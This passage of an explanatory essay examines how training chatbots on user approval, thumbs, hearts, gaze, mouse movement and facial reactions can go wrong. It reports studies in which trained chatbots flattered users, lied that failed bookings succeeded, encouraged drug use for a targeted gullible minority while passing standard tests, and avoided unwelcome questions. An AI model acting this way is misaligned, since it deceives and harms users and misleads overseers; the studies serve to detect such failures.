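Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first notice, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

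The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of data that the company had just added to training, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups without becoming more useful would have passed it.

### How training can break a reliable correlation

Thumbs-ups may be a good sign of satisfaction until a company trains a model to get them. In the example below, approval equals usefulness plus twice the amount of flattery, because flattery pleases people in the moment. Value to users equals usefulness minus flattery, because flattery misleads them later.

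| Version of the chatbot | Usefulness | Flattery | Approval | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Old version 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Old version 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Version 3, made more useful | 8 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Version 3, made more flattering | 6 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

The three old versions flatter people equally, so approval and value rise together, with a correlation of 1. An analyst who checked the old data would conclude that approval is an excellent measure of value.

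Training then changes whatever raises approval most. Suppose one round of training can add either 2 points of usefulness or 3 points of flattery. The flattery would raise approval by 6 and the usefulness by only 2, so training produces the last version in the table. Approval rises from 8 to 14, while value falls from 5 to 2. The correlation held only while flattery stayed the same, and training on approval increased flattery.

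A second problem arises even if people never reward flattery, because companies usually train chatbots on a reward model's predictions of approval, and those predictions contain errors. If the chatbot writes four equally good replies and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring reply will on average be overrated by about one standard deviation of those errors. Training on that reply then reinforces whatever caused the reward model to overrate it.

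### Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published figures from a live test of this kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart, or "Love Reaction", that people could leave on a message from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose it partly because it correlated with users coming back. When new users gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of messages, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts.

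Users left a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one, using a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. They then used the model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in hearts in past A/B tests. None of those versions had been trained to get hearts, so the check didn't show whether the correlation would hold for a chatbot that had been.

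Next, they trained three versions of a chatbot using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
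| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. We don't know whether users who left no heart on a reply were pleased, disappointed or just uninterested in reacting. The reward model treated all replies without hearts the same way, as examples that did not earn one.

The version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason, such as to someone who had typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Adding a goodbye doesn't make the conversation any better, though. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. When a user said that their day was going badly, the reward model scored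 a reply that offered encouragement and a list of resources higher than one that asked what was wrong.

Han and colleagues say their method raised hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. This is roughly true of the moderate version, but the other version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. They also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones and mainly rewarded a positive tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

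The reward model correctly predicted that both versions would get more hearts, so its predictions still matched users' behaviour after the training, at least in direction. The link between hearts and satisfaction is doubtful, and the correlation of 0.95 could not test it. Han and colleagues suggest trying retention and trust as signals next, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single reply.

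### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used a simulation to look for more serious side effects than needless goodbyes. They had one language model play users and give positive or negative feedback, and trained another on that feedback over several rounds.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a harmful habit and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. The chatbot had already been through ordinary safety training, yet within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence.

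Most real people would not reward such advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users who would. The chatbot learned to recognise them from the description of their character and gave harmful advice almost only to them. A calculation with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Of 1,000 users, let 20 be easily led:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Thumbs-ups from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-ups from 20 easily led users | Total |
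|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice to everyone | 686 | 4 | 690 |
| Harmful encouragement to everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Good advice to the 980, encouragement to the 20 | 686 | 18 | 704 |

Treating the two groups differently produces the highest approval. A company that looked only at average approval would see a rise from 69.0% to 70.4% and might take this for a modest improvement.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot began to talk people out of travelling instead of lying to them, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original,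 and showed none at all when only 2% of users were easily led.

The study's main limitation is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues decided which users would reward which advice and wrote hints of gullibility into the users' descriptions, although they report that the exact hints did not matter. They acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, but say their argument requires only a small minority of real people to give such feedback.

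Later evidence from real users makes that assumption more plausible. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, the potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some people who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

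These are correlations among people who chose to leave feedback. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may really want to defer to a chatbot, in which case their approval would be sincere and lasting. The study supports the claim that people sometimes approve of replies that may harm them, but it does not show that training on approval taught Claude to give such replies, or that any company's chatbot has learned to pick out vulnerable users as the simulated one did.

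### Flattery in models tested in 2026

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people's votes favour flattery from chatbots only weakly. A strong preference would have made training on votes an obvious explanation for the flattery. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons. In an earlier check, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

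| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this preference is also justified, because a chatbot should agree with people who are right. In the first two collections, the gap was about 14 points when the user made a correct factual claim. However, when users of Chatbot Arena made a moral or personal claim that the grader judged to be wrong, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button, since its voters judge replies to their own questions. A preference for agreement that is weak on average can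 therefore be strong in the cases where agreement does the most harm.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, approached the question from the other side, by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. The models first learn to predict text, then learn from examples of good replies, and only then learn from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. These are the averages across the three models:

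| Test | After text prediction | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates users seeking advice, or avoids challenging them | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. This is good evidence that removing human votes from training would not remove flattery. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the models tested have at most 8 billion parameters and learned from published datasets, not from a live stream of thumbs-ups. The example replies used in training may also have passed on flattery. Developers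 often have existing models write some of these replies, as OpenAI does, and those models may have had preference training themselves.

The last test counts emotional validation as sycophancy, although comforting someone is often right. Partly for this reason, no single percentage describes how much current chatbots flatter people. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists earlier studies in which measured sycophancy varied with the model's family and size, the user's language and the topic.

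Information about the user can also make a chatbot more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a question together with a profile of the person asking it. Placing the profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without any further training. So a chatbot that remembers Ravi as a proud risk-taker may be more likely to praise the food truck.

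Chatbots can also flatter users by avoiding a subject. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect implies that they would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The models themselves labelled the questions and did not always agree on the labels. In an ordinary chat the user chooses the question, so this tendency matters more for agents that decide which tasks to take on.

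### The case for user feedback

Approval is still some evidence of what people want. Thumbs and hearts cost the company nothing, and users give a great many of them in total. At one heart per thousand messages, Meta would need 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 hearts it used for training, which is feasible for a very popular chatbot.

The feedback also comes from the people the chatbot serves. The usual alternative is to pay annotators who follow the company's guidelines, but Han and colleagues argue that they have different goals and circumstances from ordinary users. Ravi also knows things an annotator can't, such as whether the chatbot's recipe worked or its advice about his landlord helped. OpenAI still considers the thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

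One advantage of annotators, Williams and colleagues point out, is that a chatbot normally has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person as it can to a user.

A company could also ask people in general terms what they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary chatbot. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, and most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the instructions. But some who asked for truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. The instructions were a few sentences long and probably reflect what came to mind first. Ravi could sincerely ask for the truth in such a survey and still press thumbs-up when the chatbot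 praises his food truck, much like Maya with her documentaries.

Approval therefore seems most useful for finding faults and as one reward among several, as long as the company evaluates the chatbot with a measure it did not train on. For example, it could ask a sample of users a month later whether the advice had been good. By then Ravi would know how the food truck was doing, and the pleasure of the praise would have worn off.

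### When the chatbot changes what people want

Asking people later assumes that their preferences have stayed the same, but a chatbot they talk to every evening may have changed them.

Suppose one chatbot policy leaves Ravi's tastes unchanged, and he would rate the resulting year 6 out of 10 both before and after it. Another policy gradually changes what he enjoys, and he would rate the resulting year 3 by his initial preferences and 9 by his final ones.

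| Standard | Policy that leaves his tastes alone | Policy that changes his tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 6 | 3 |
| Final preferences | 6 | 9 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 6 |

The first policy is better by Ravi's initial preferences, and the second is better by his final ones. If we give the initial preferences a weight of w and the final ones a weight of 1 − w, the second policy scores 9 − 6w, so it ties with the first when w is one half and is better when w is smaller. We can't determine w from Ravi's ratings. Even comparing the 9 with the 6 assumes that he uses the scale in the same way after he has changed.

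If we knew more about Ravi's year, we might form an opinion about it, but that opinion would not follow from the ratings. In one version, the chatbot coaxes him into practising the piano, which he expects to find dull and comes to love. In another, it gets him to prefer its company to that of his friends. Many people would approve of the first change and object to the second, although the ratings are identical. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the same point with their own example and conclude that the right standard may be impossible to identify from the formal description alone.

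In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values seeing the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive after the third theory, so the system scores higher by converting him. If it uses only his final preferences, the total is positive from the first. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closest to using final preferences, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. A company that asks Ravi at the end of the year has also chosen to rely on his final preferences, perhaps without noticing.

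Using only a person's initial preferences avoids rewarding the system for converting Bob, but it can hold people to views they would otherwise have outgrown. It can also harm them, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

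Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence that people may object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious standard allows a policy only if every set of preferences the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If doing nothing means leaving Ravi's tastes alone, this standard protects his friendships but also rules out the piano, since his initial preferences give both changes a 3.

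The company could ask Ravi beforehand which changes he would welcome. He might well say he would like to be someone who plays the piano, even though he expects to dislike the practice, but he is unlikely to say he would like to lose interest in his friends. His answers would help the company distinguish these two cases, which it can't tell apart from the ratings. But relying on them would give his present preferences authority over those he would have after the change.

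## Gaze and mouse movement as signs of preference

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But everyone who reads a chatbot's reply looks at it, and many people also move a mouse over it or scroll. These are forms of implicit feedback, signals people give without meaning to rate anything. If a company could infer preferences from these signals, it would have data on nearly every reply without asking users for ratings.

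Whether gaze can show what people prefer depends on why they look longer at some things than at others. Much of the research on this comes from experiments with snacks.

### The attentional drift-diffusion model

Suppose Priya has to choose between pretzels on the left of a screen and chocolate on the right. She has already rated the pretzels 5 and the chocolate 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. She looks back and forth between them before pressing a key.

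Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, describe this as a gradual build-up of evidence. In their attentional drift-diffusion model, a running total x starts at 0. Priya takes the pretzels if it reaches +1 and the chocolate if it reaches −1. Evidence builds up faster for the snack she is looking at, because the other one counts for only part of its value. Every millisecond, the total changes as follows:

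looking left: new x = old x + d(r_left − θ × r_right) + noise

looking right: new x = old x + d(θ × r_left − r_right) + noise

Here r_left and r_right are the values of the two snacks, d sets the speed, and θ is the share of a snack's value that counts while she is looking at the other one. Her gaze makes no difference if θ is 1, and she ignores the snack she isn't looking at if θ is 0.

Krajbich and colleagues estimated θ at 0.3 and d at 0.0002. With those values, looking at the pretzels moves the total towards them by 1,000 × 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 6), or 0.64 a second. Looking at the chocolate moves it the other way by 0.90 a second. If Priya divides her looking time equally, the total drifts towards the chocolate on average. If she spends two thirds of the time looking at the pretzels, it drifts towards the pretzels, even though she rated them lower. Because of the noise, she could still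 choose either. Assuming her gaze switches quickly, the model predicts that she takes the pretzels 34% of the time when she looks at both equally and 65% when she spends two thirds of the time on the pretzels.

The estimates came from 39 students who had not eaten for three hours. They rated 70 snacks, made 100 choices between pairs while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and then ate a snack they had picked. They chose the higher-rated snack only 78% of the time. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* notes that in this experiment people more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both the same.

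The data gave little support to the idea that people look longer at what they like. A student's first look was about equally likely to land on the better or the worse snack, and the length of later looks, apart from the last, did not depend on how highly the student had rated the snack in view. Position mattered more than rating for the first look, since students looked left first 74% of the time. Those who did so most often also tended to choose the snack on the left more often. So a long look at a snack may be part of the reason a student chooses it, rather than a sign that the student already preferred it.

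### Experiments that control looking time

Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of where people happen to look can't prove that looking affects choice. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers controlled how long people saw each option. In one, 60 people saw pictures of two snacks in alternation, one for 0.9 seconds at a time and the other for 0.3 seconds, and then chose which to eat. Longer viewing raised a snack's chance of being chosen by about 7 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant result. In similar experiments, the increase was 11 points for food that people liked or felt neutral about and 10 points for art posters.

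When people disliked a food, looking at it longer lowered the chance of choosing it by 7 percentage points. The model predicts this reversal. If both snacks are worth −5 to Priya, looking at the left one changes the total by d × (−5 + 1.5), which is negative and therefore favours the right one. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* also notes that people choose unpleasant items less often when they look at them longer. A system that treated every long look as a sign of liking would be wrong about choices between options people dislike.

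The effect doesn't require liking. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) found that manipulating people's attention biased their simple judgements about what they saw, as the model predicts.

However, controlling how long people look at an item has a fairly small effect on whether they choose it. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which this typically moved the chance of choosing an item by 2 to 4 percentage points from 50%. The snack experiment fits this range, since its 7-point gap between long and short viewing is about 3.5 points either side of 50%. With θ at 0.3, the model implies a much larger effect, as in Priya's move from 34% to 65%. These comparisons are rough because the manipulations differ in strength,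 but they suggest that something besides the effect of gaze on choice contributes to the link between looking and choosing.

### Looking after the decision

Zylberberg and colleagues, who include one of the model's inventors, think people do some of their looking after they have made up their minds. Priya settles on the chocolate, looks at it about a third of a second later, and presses the key slightly after that, so her last look predicts her choice but didn't influence it.

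They tested two predictions of the original model on data from earlier food experiments. The first was that people's last look is a better guide to their choice when both snacks are highly rated, because if Priya discounts the snack she isn't looking at by 70%, she takes more off a highly rated snack. But the last look was no better a guide for highly rated snacks, and in some of the data it was a worse one. The second was that when people choose the snack they had rated lower, they will have spent an unusually large share of the time looking at it. But the extra time people spent looking at the chosen snack was about the same whether or not the choice agreed with their ratings.

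A model in which gaze only follows the decision correctly predicted both results, and also that people would keep shifting their gaze towards the chosen snack just after pressing the key. But it couldn't explain why a longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it, even when they then looked at the other one. Combining the two models didn't fit all the data either. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects what happens both before and after the decision. Brain recordings support the idea that gaze influences the decision while it is being made. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that looking at an option strengthened signals associated with its accumulated value.

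*Eye Movements in Risky Choice* reports that the last place people looked before choosing was enough to predict 67.3% of their choices between gambles. But if a shopper is looking at a product because she is about to click on it, a shop learns little from her gaze that it won't learn from the click a moment later. Gaze would be more useful when no click follows, as when someone reads a chatbot's answer and closes the window. Predictions are also harder to check in such cases, because there is no recorded choice to compare them with.

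### Working back from gaze to value

If we know how looking affects choosing, we can correct for it. Suppose that over many choices Priya spends 60% of her looking time on the pretzels, perhaps because they are always on the left, and picks each snack half the time. From her choices alone we would infer that she values them equally. In the drift-diffusion model, the extra looking gives the pretzels an advantage, so she must value the chocolate more for the choices to come out even. On average, the evidence balances when

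r_pretzels × (0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = r_chocolate × (0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6)

This makes the chocolate worth about 1.24 times as much as the pretzels (0.72/0.58). If looking had no effect on her choices, the two values would be equal. As with Nora's doughnuts, the inferred preference depends on which bias we assume. The normative assumption is easier to accept here than it was for Nora, because few people would say they want a snack more because it is on the left.

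In *Inverting Cognitive Models with Machine Learning to Infer Preferences from Fixations*, Russek, Callaway and Griffiths (2023) used neural networks to infer preferences from eye movements. A neural network usually needs a lot of data to learn how preferences relate to behaviour, and eye-tracking data are scarce. The researchers therefore used a cognitive model, a mathematical description of how people look and choose, to generate eye movements for simulated people whose food preferences they had set. They trained a network to infer those preferences from the simulated eye movements. They also used the simulated data to help prepare a network to predict real people's food ratings from their eye movements.

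The method gave a "slight improvement" over inferring preferences from choices alone. It also allowed predictions before the person had chosen, which matters more for an assistant meant to help with the choice. Its accuracy depends partly on how well the cognitive model describes people, and Zylberberg and colleagues found that several leading models of gaze and choice make the same two wrong predictions about food choices. Training on real data can correct some of the resulting errors, depending on how much data researchers have.

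Gaze can also help to predict choices between new options. Glaholt, Wu and Reingold (2009), in *Predicting preference from fixations*, asked people to pick their favourite from a grid of eight faces. The researchers ranked features by how long people had looked at them, then used the ranking to predict which of two new combinations of features people would prefer. The predictions succeeded. The ranking came from gaze at the earlier faces, so looking at the new ones can't explain this.

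### Webcam and mouse data from chatbot users

Chang and colleagues applied this research to chatbots, outside the laboratory. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 83 people who took part, 59 remained after the researchers reviewed their work and removed 24, partly because of summaries that suggested little effort. The resulting dataset is called IFLLM.

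Each worker picked a topic that they had probably heard of but didn't know well, and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 cases, two language models answered side by side, and the worker said which answer they preferred. With the worker's consent, a program used webcam images to estimate where they were looking. The website stored this estimate and the mouse position about ten times a second.

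The researchers used these records to calculate how long each worker looked at each answer, how far they read and how long the mouse stayed over each text. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of multiple decision trees, to predict the preferred answer, and tested it on comparisons left out of the training data.

| Information used to predict the preferred answer | Correct |
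|---|---|
| Text, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 without special training | 53.0% |
| Text, with a small language model trained on workers' choices | 55.5% |
| Gaze and text length | 60.9% |
| Mouse and text length | 62.7% |
| Gaze, mouse and text length | 64.2% |

The best predictor therefore gets about 36 of every 100 comparisons wrong, compared with about 45 for the trained text model and 50 for a coin toss. Chang and colleagues think text was a poor guide because widely used chatbots seldom make mistakes that are obvious to someone new to a topic. Adding gaze to the mouse data corrected only about 10 of the 695 predictions, so most of the improvement was available without a camera.

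The figure of 64% may also be somewhat too high. Before the test, Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements by training on all the data. If this included the comparisons they later used for testing, the predictor had an unfair advantage. A random forest that used every measurement was right 60.7% of the time. A few workers also did most of the tasks, so it is hard to tell how well the predictor would work for somebody new.

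Labels that are wrong 36% of the time can still be useful if the errors are independent. If five people with the same preference compared the same two answers, a majority of the predictions would be right about 75% of the time, given independent errors. But if people spend longer on a long answer whether or not they like it, the errors will all favour long answers, and adding more people would make the wrong result look more certain.

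The signals were weaker when workers saw one answer at a time, as chatbot users usually do. Gaze, mouse movement and text length together explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Prediction was difficult partly because workers rarely changed their rating during a session. The researchers also asked whether the latest answer was better than the previous one, and after they balanced the data, the predictor was right 62.9% of the time.

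Better equipment might help. Chang and colleagues mention two 2025 projects by Lopez-Cardona and others. GazeReward used eye movements to improve a reward model, and OASST-ETC used special laboratory equipment to record people's gaze as they read chatbot responses. Chang and colleagues consider OASST-ETC unsuitable for finding out whether chatbots could learn from ordinary users, because it needed that equipment and did not include mouse movements. They also cite an experiment on AI-generated images in which gaze predicted which of two images people chose 68% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 64% for text, although images and text are too different for a direct comparison. People's eyes began to favour the chosen image about a second before they gave their decision.

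### Training chatbots on the predicted preferences

Chang and colleagues then tested whether more accurate predictions would produce better chatbots. They first trained eight small language models to imitate the answers in the dataset. Next they used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other. They repeated this second stage with labels from different sources. GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this stage.

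| Source of the preference labels | Labels that match workers' choices | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100% | +0.11 |
| Trained text model | 55% | +0.12 |
| Gaze and text length | 61% | +0.11 |
| Mouse and text length | 63% | +0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse and text length | 64% | +0.19 |

Each change has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse labels clearly did better than the workers' choices, even though the two differed in more than a third of cases. Taken at face value, this would mean a chatbot company learns more about what makes a good answer from where people put the mouse than from what they say they prefer.

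The comparison isn't fair, though. The researchers trained on the predicted labels with a version of the method that gives more weight to labels the predictor is confident about. Workers had not said how confident they were, so their choices all counted equally, even when they could barely decide. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor result for workers' choices to this difference. They could have separated the effect of the labels from that of the weighting by training on the predicted labels without confidence weights, or by asking workers how sure they were.

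The most accurate labels didn't produce the best chatbots. Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy from 63% to 64% but cut the improvement in score from 0.35 to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suspect that the training picked up noise in the webcam data. The paper's abstract reports the 64% accuracy alongside a near tripling of the improvement in quality, but the two results come from different predictors.

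It is also unclear whether the better-scoring chatbots were any closer to what the workers wanted. GPT-4.1 mini scored the new answers on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and helpfulness, and the original workers were not asked to compare them. If mouse movements correlate with qualities that GPT-4.1 mini scores highly, training on them will raise the score even where the workers' tastes differ. Brevity may be one such quality, because training on the mouse labels made answers about 11% shorter. But it can't explain the whole advantage, since training on the gaze labels shortened answers almost as much and raised the score by only 0.11.

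A small check with people gives the results some support. Pairs of workers scored one of the eight models' answers to 30 questions, searching the internet to verify a claim in each answer. The model's average overall score rose by 0.38 after training on the combined gaze and mouse labels. For the text labels, the paper gives the change as −0.41 in one place and −0.05 in another, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. On the same 30 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose by 0.47 with either set of labels. The check did not include the mouse-only labels, which had produced the largest improvement in the main test.

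### Length, layout and scrolling

Chang and colleagues found that workers tended to read further into answers they preferred and spend more time on them. But the length of an answer affects both measurements. Someone who reads a 400-word answer and a 200-word answer to the end at the same speed spends twice as long on the first, even if she thinks it is padded.

The researchers partly controlled for answer length by giving the random forest the length of each answer and the share of it that the worker had read. The model relied much less on length than on gaze and mouse data, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Length may still contribute, because reading time itself contains information about length, and a random forest may use reading time in its place.

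Scrolling explains some of the mouse's apparent value. Long answers didn't fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse to the box and scroll, which made mouse position a rough record of how far they had read. When an answer was short enough to fit, the mouse had little connection with where the worker was looking. The random forest relied more on gaze for short answers, and training on mouse labels helped most for long ones. The same predictor might not work on a phone or on a page that shows the whole answer at once.

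Workers also read the left answer faster than the right one. They concentrated on the opening words of the right answer, but slightly further down in the left one. A company that compared raw reading times could therefore mistake an effect of position for a difference in quality. Similarly, the students' habit of looking left first was associated with choosing the snack on the left.

Some of the signal may also have arisen after workers had decided. Workers gave their preference by answering questions below the two texts, and the researchers tried to exclude the time spent on those questions from some measurements, but other measurements covered the whole record. Even careful filtering would leave in the moments between deciding and answering, when Zylberberg and colleagues found that people's eyes tend to move to the option they have chosen.

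A company could test for most of these effects by showing the same two answers with their sides swapped, matching them for length, and displaying them in full so that nobody has to scroll. If mouse movement and gaze still predicted preferences about as well, they would reflect more than the page design. The workers in this experiment knew they would have to rate every answer, so the company would also need to test people who read normally and learn only afterwards that it wants their opinion. Even a predictor that passed these tests could become less reliable once a company trained chatbots on it, for instance if the chatbots learned to write answers that take more scrolling.

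## Faces, pulse and brain error signals as rewards for machines

Gaze and mouse movement mainly show what a person is attending to. Some researchers hope that involuntary reactions, such as a frown, a racing pulse or a change in brain activity, will also show whether the person approves. A machine could then learn what people want while they simply watch it work.

Suppose Ines packs boxes beside a robot arm that sorts cans into a recycling bin, and she frowns when the arm drops a glass jar in with the cans. To learn from her frown, the robot needs a sensor to detect it, a decoder to estimate what it indicates, and a formula to convert that estimate into a reward.

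### Rewards from observers' faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues built such a system for facial reactions in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). To train the decoder, they needed cases where they already knew what people wanted, so they gave participants a financial stake in how well a machine performed.

Seventeen people, most of them computer science students, watched a bus move around a grid on a screen. The bus earned them $6 for each passenger it picked up, and cost them $1 for each roadblock it hit and $5 for each parked car. They knew a camera was recording their reactions for research, but not that a machine would learn from these reactions.

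A program called OpenFace tracked their head movements and the activity of individual facial muscles 30 times a second. A neural network then used a few seconds of these measurements to estimate the probability that the bus had just earned $6, lost $1 or lost $5. It made these estimates directly from the measurements, without labelling emotions.

When the bus later has to learn from a face, it doesn't know which object is worth what. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects, and the bus starts by treating them as equally likely. After each event it updates them using Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

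new P(assignment) ∝ old P(assignment) × P(reward the assignment gives that object | facial reaction)

Suppose Ines is watching, the bus runs into object A and then object B, and the network gives these probabilities:

| | +6 | −1 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her reaction to A | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Her reaction to B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The assignment in which A is worth +6 and B is worth −5 scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, the highest of the six. The six scores add up to 0.67, so this assignment's probability is now about 30%, up from 17% at the start. After two reactions, no assignment clearly stands out, but the bus can keep going until one does.

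Cui and colleagues measured how well an inferred ranking of the objects matched the true one on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), where guessing averages 0. The six researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the recordings with the objects disguised. They averaged 0.21, and only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on recordings that were left out of its training but showed the same 17 people.

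They then ran a live test in which ten new people watched a bus that updated its estimates as it drove. The bus earned more than one that moved at random with nine of the people, and with seven it ended up favouring reward assignments that lead to the best behaviour. A bus that randomly picked one of the three objects to pursue would have chosen the passenger a third of the time.

The network also transferred to a robot arm much like the one Ines works with. Fourteen of the original participants watched the arm put cans or other objects in a recycling bin, and the researchers used the network to score how positive their reactions were. They averaged the scores across people to rank eight of the arm's movements, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one. In a warehouse, though, the robot might have only Ines's face to learn from.

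### What a smile indicates

Many of the participants' reactions were smiles, but these had little connection with whether the bus had just earned or lost money. Nods and frowns were more informative, and typically began about a second and a half after the event. Even these gave little indication of the amount, because individual gestures after a $1 loss looked much like those after a $5 loss. A robot that can't tell a small mistake from a large one will make poor trade-offs between them.

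Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether faces can support such inferences. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions varied a great deal between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. The same expression could also accompany different emotions, or none, as when someone scowls because she is concentrating.

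Some later work supports them. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial poses that were even moderately reliable and specific. Viewers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. The photographs show how actors portray an emotion, which may differ from what a face does when someone feels it. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reported two studies of viewers in northern Tanzania and found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in the same faces.

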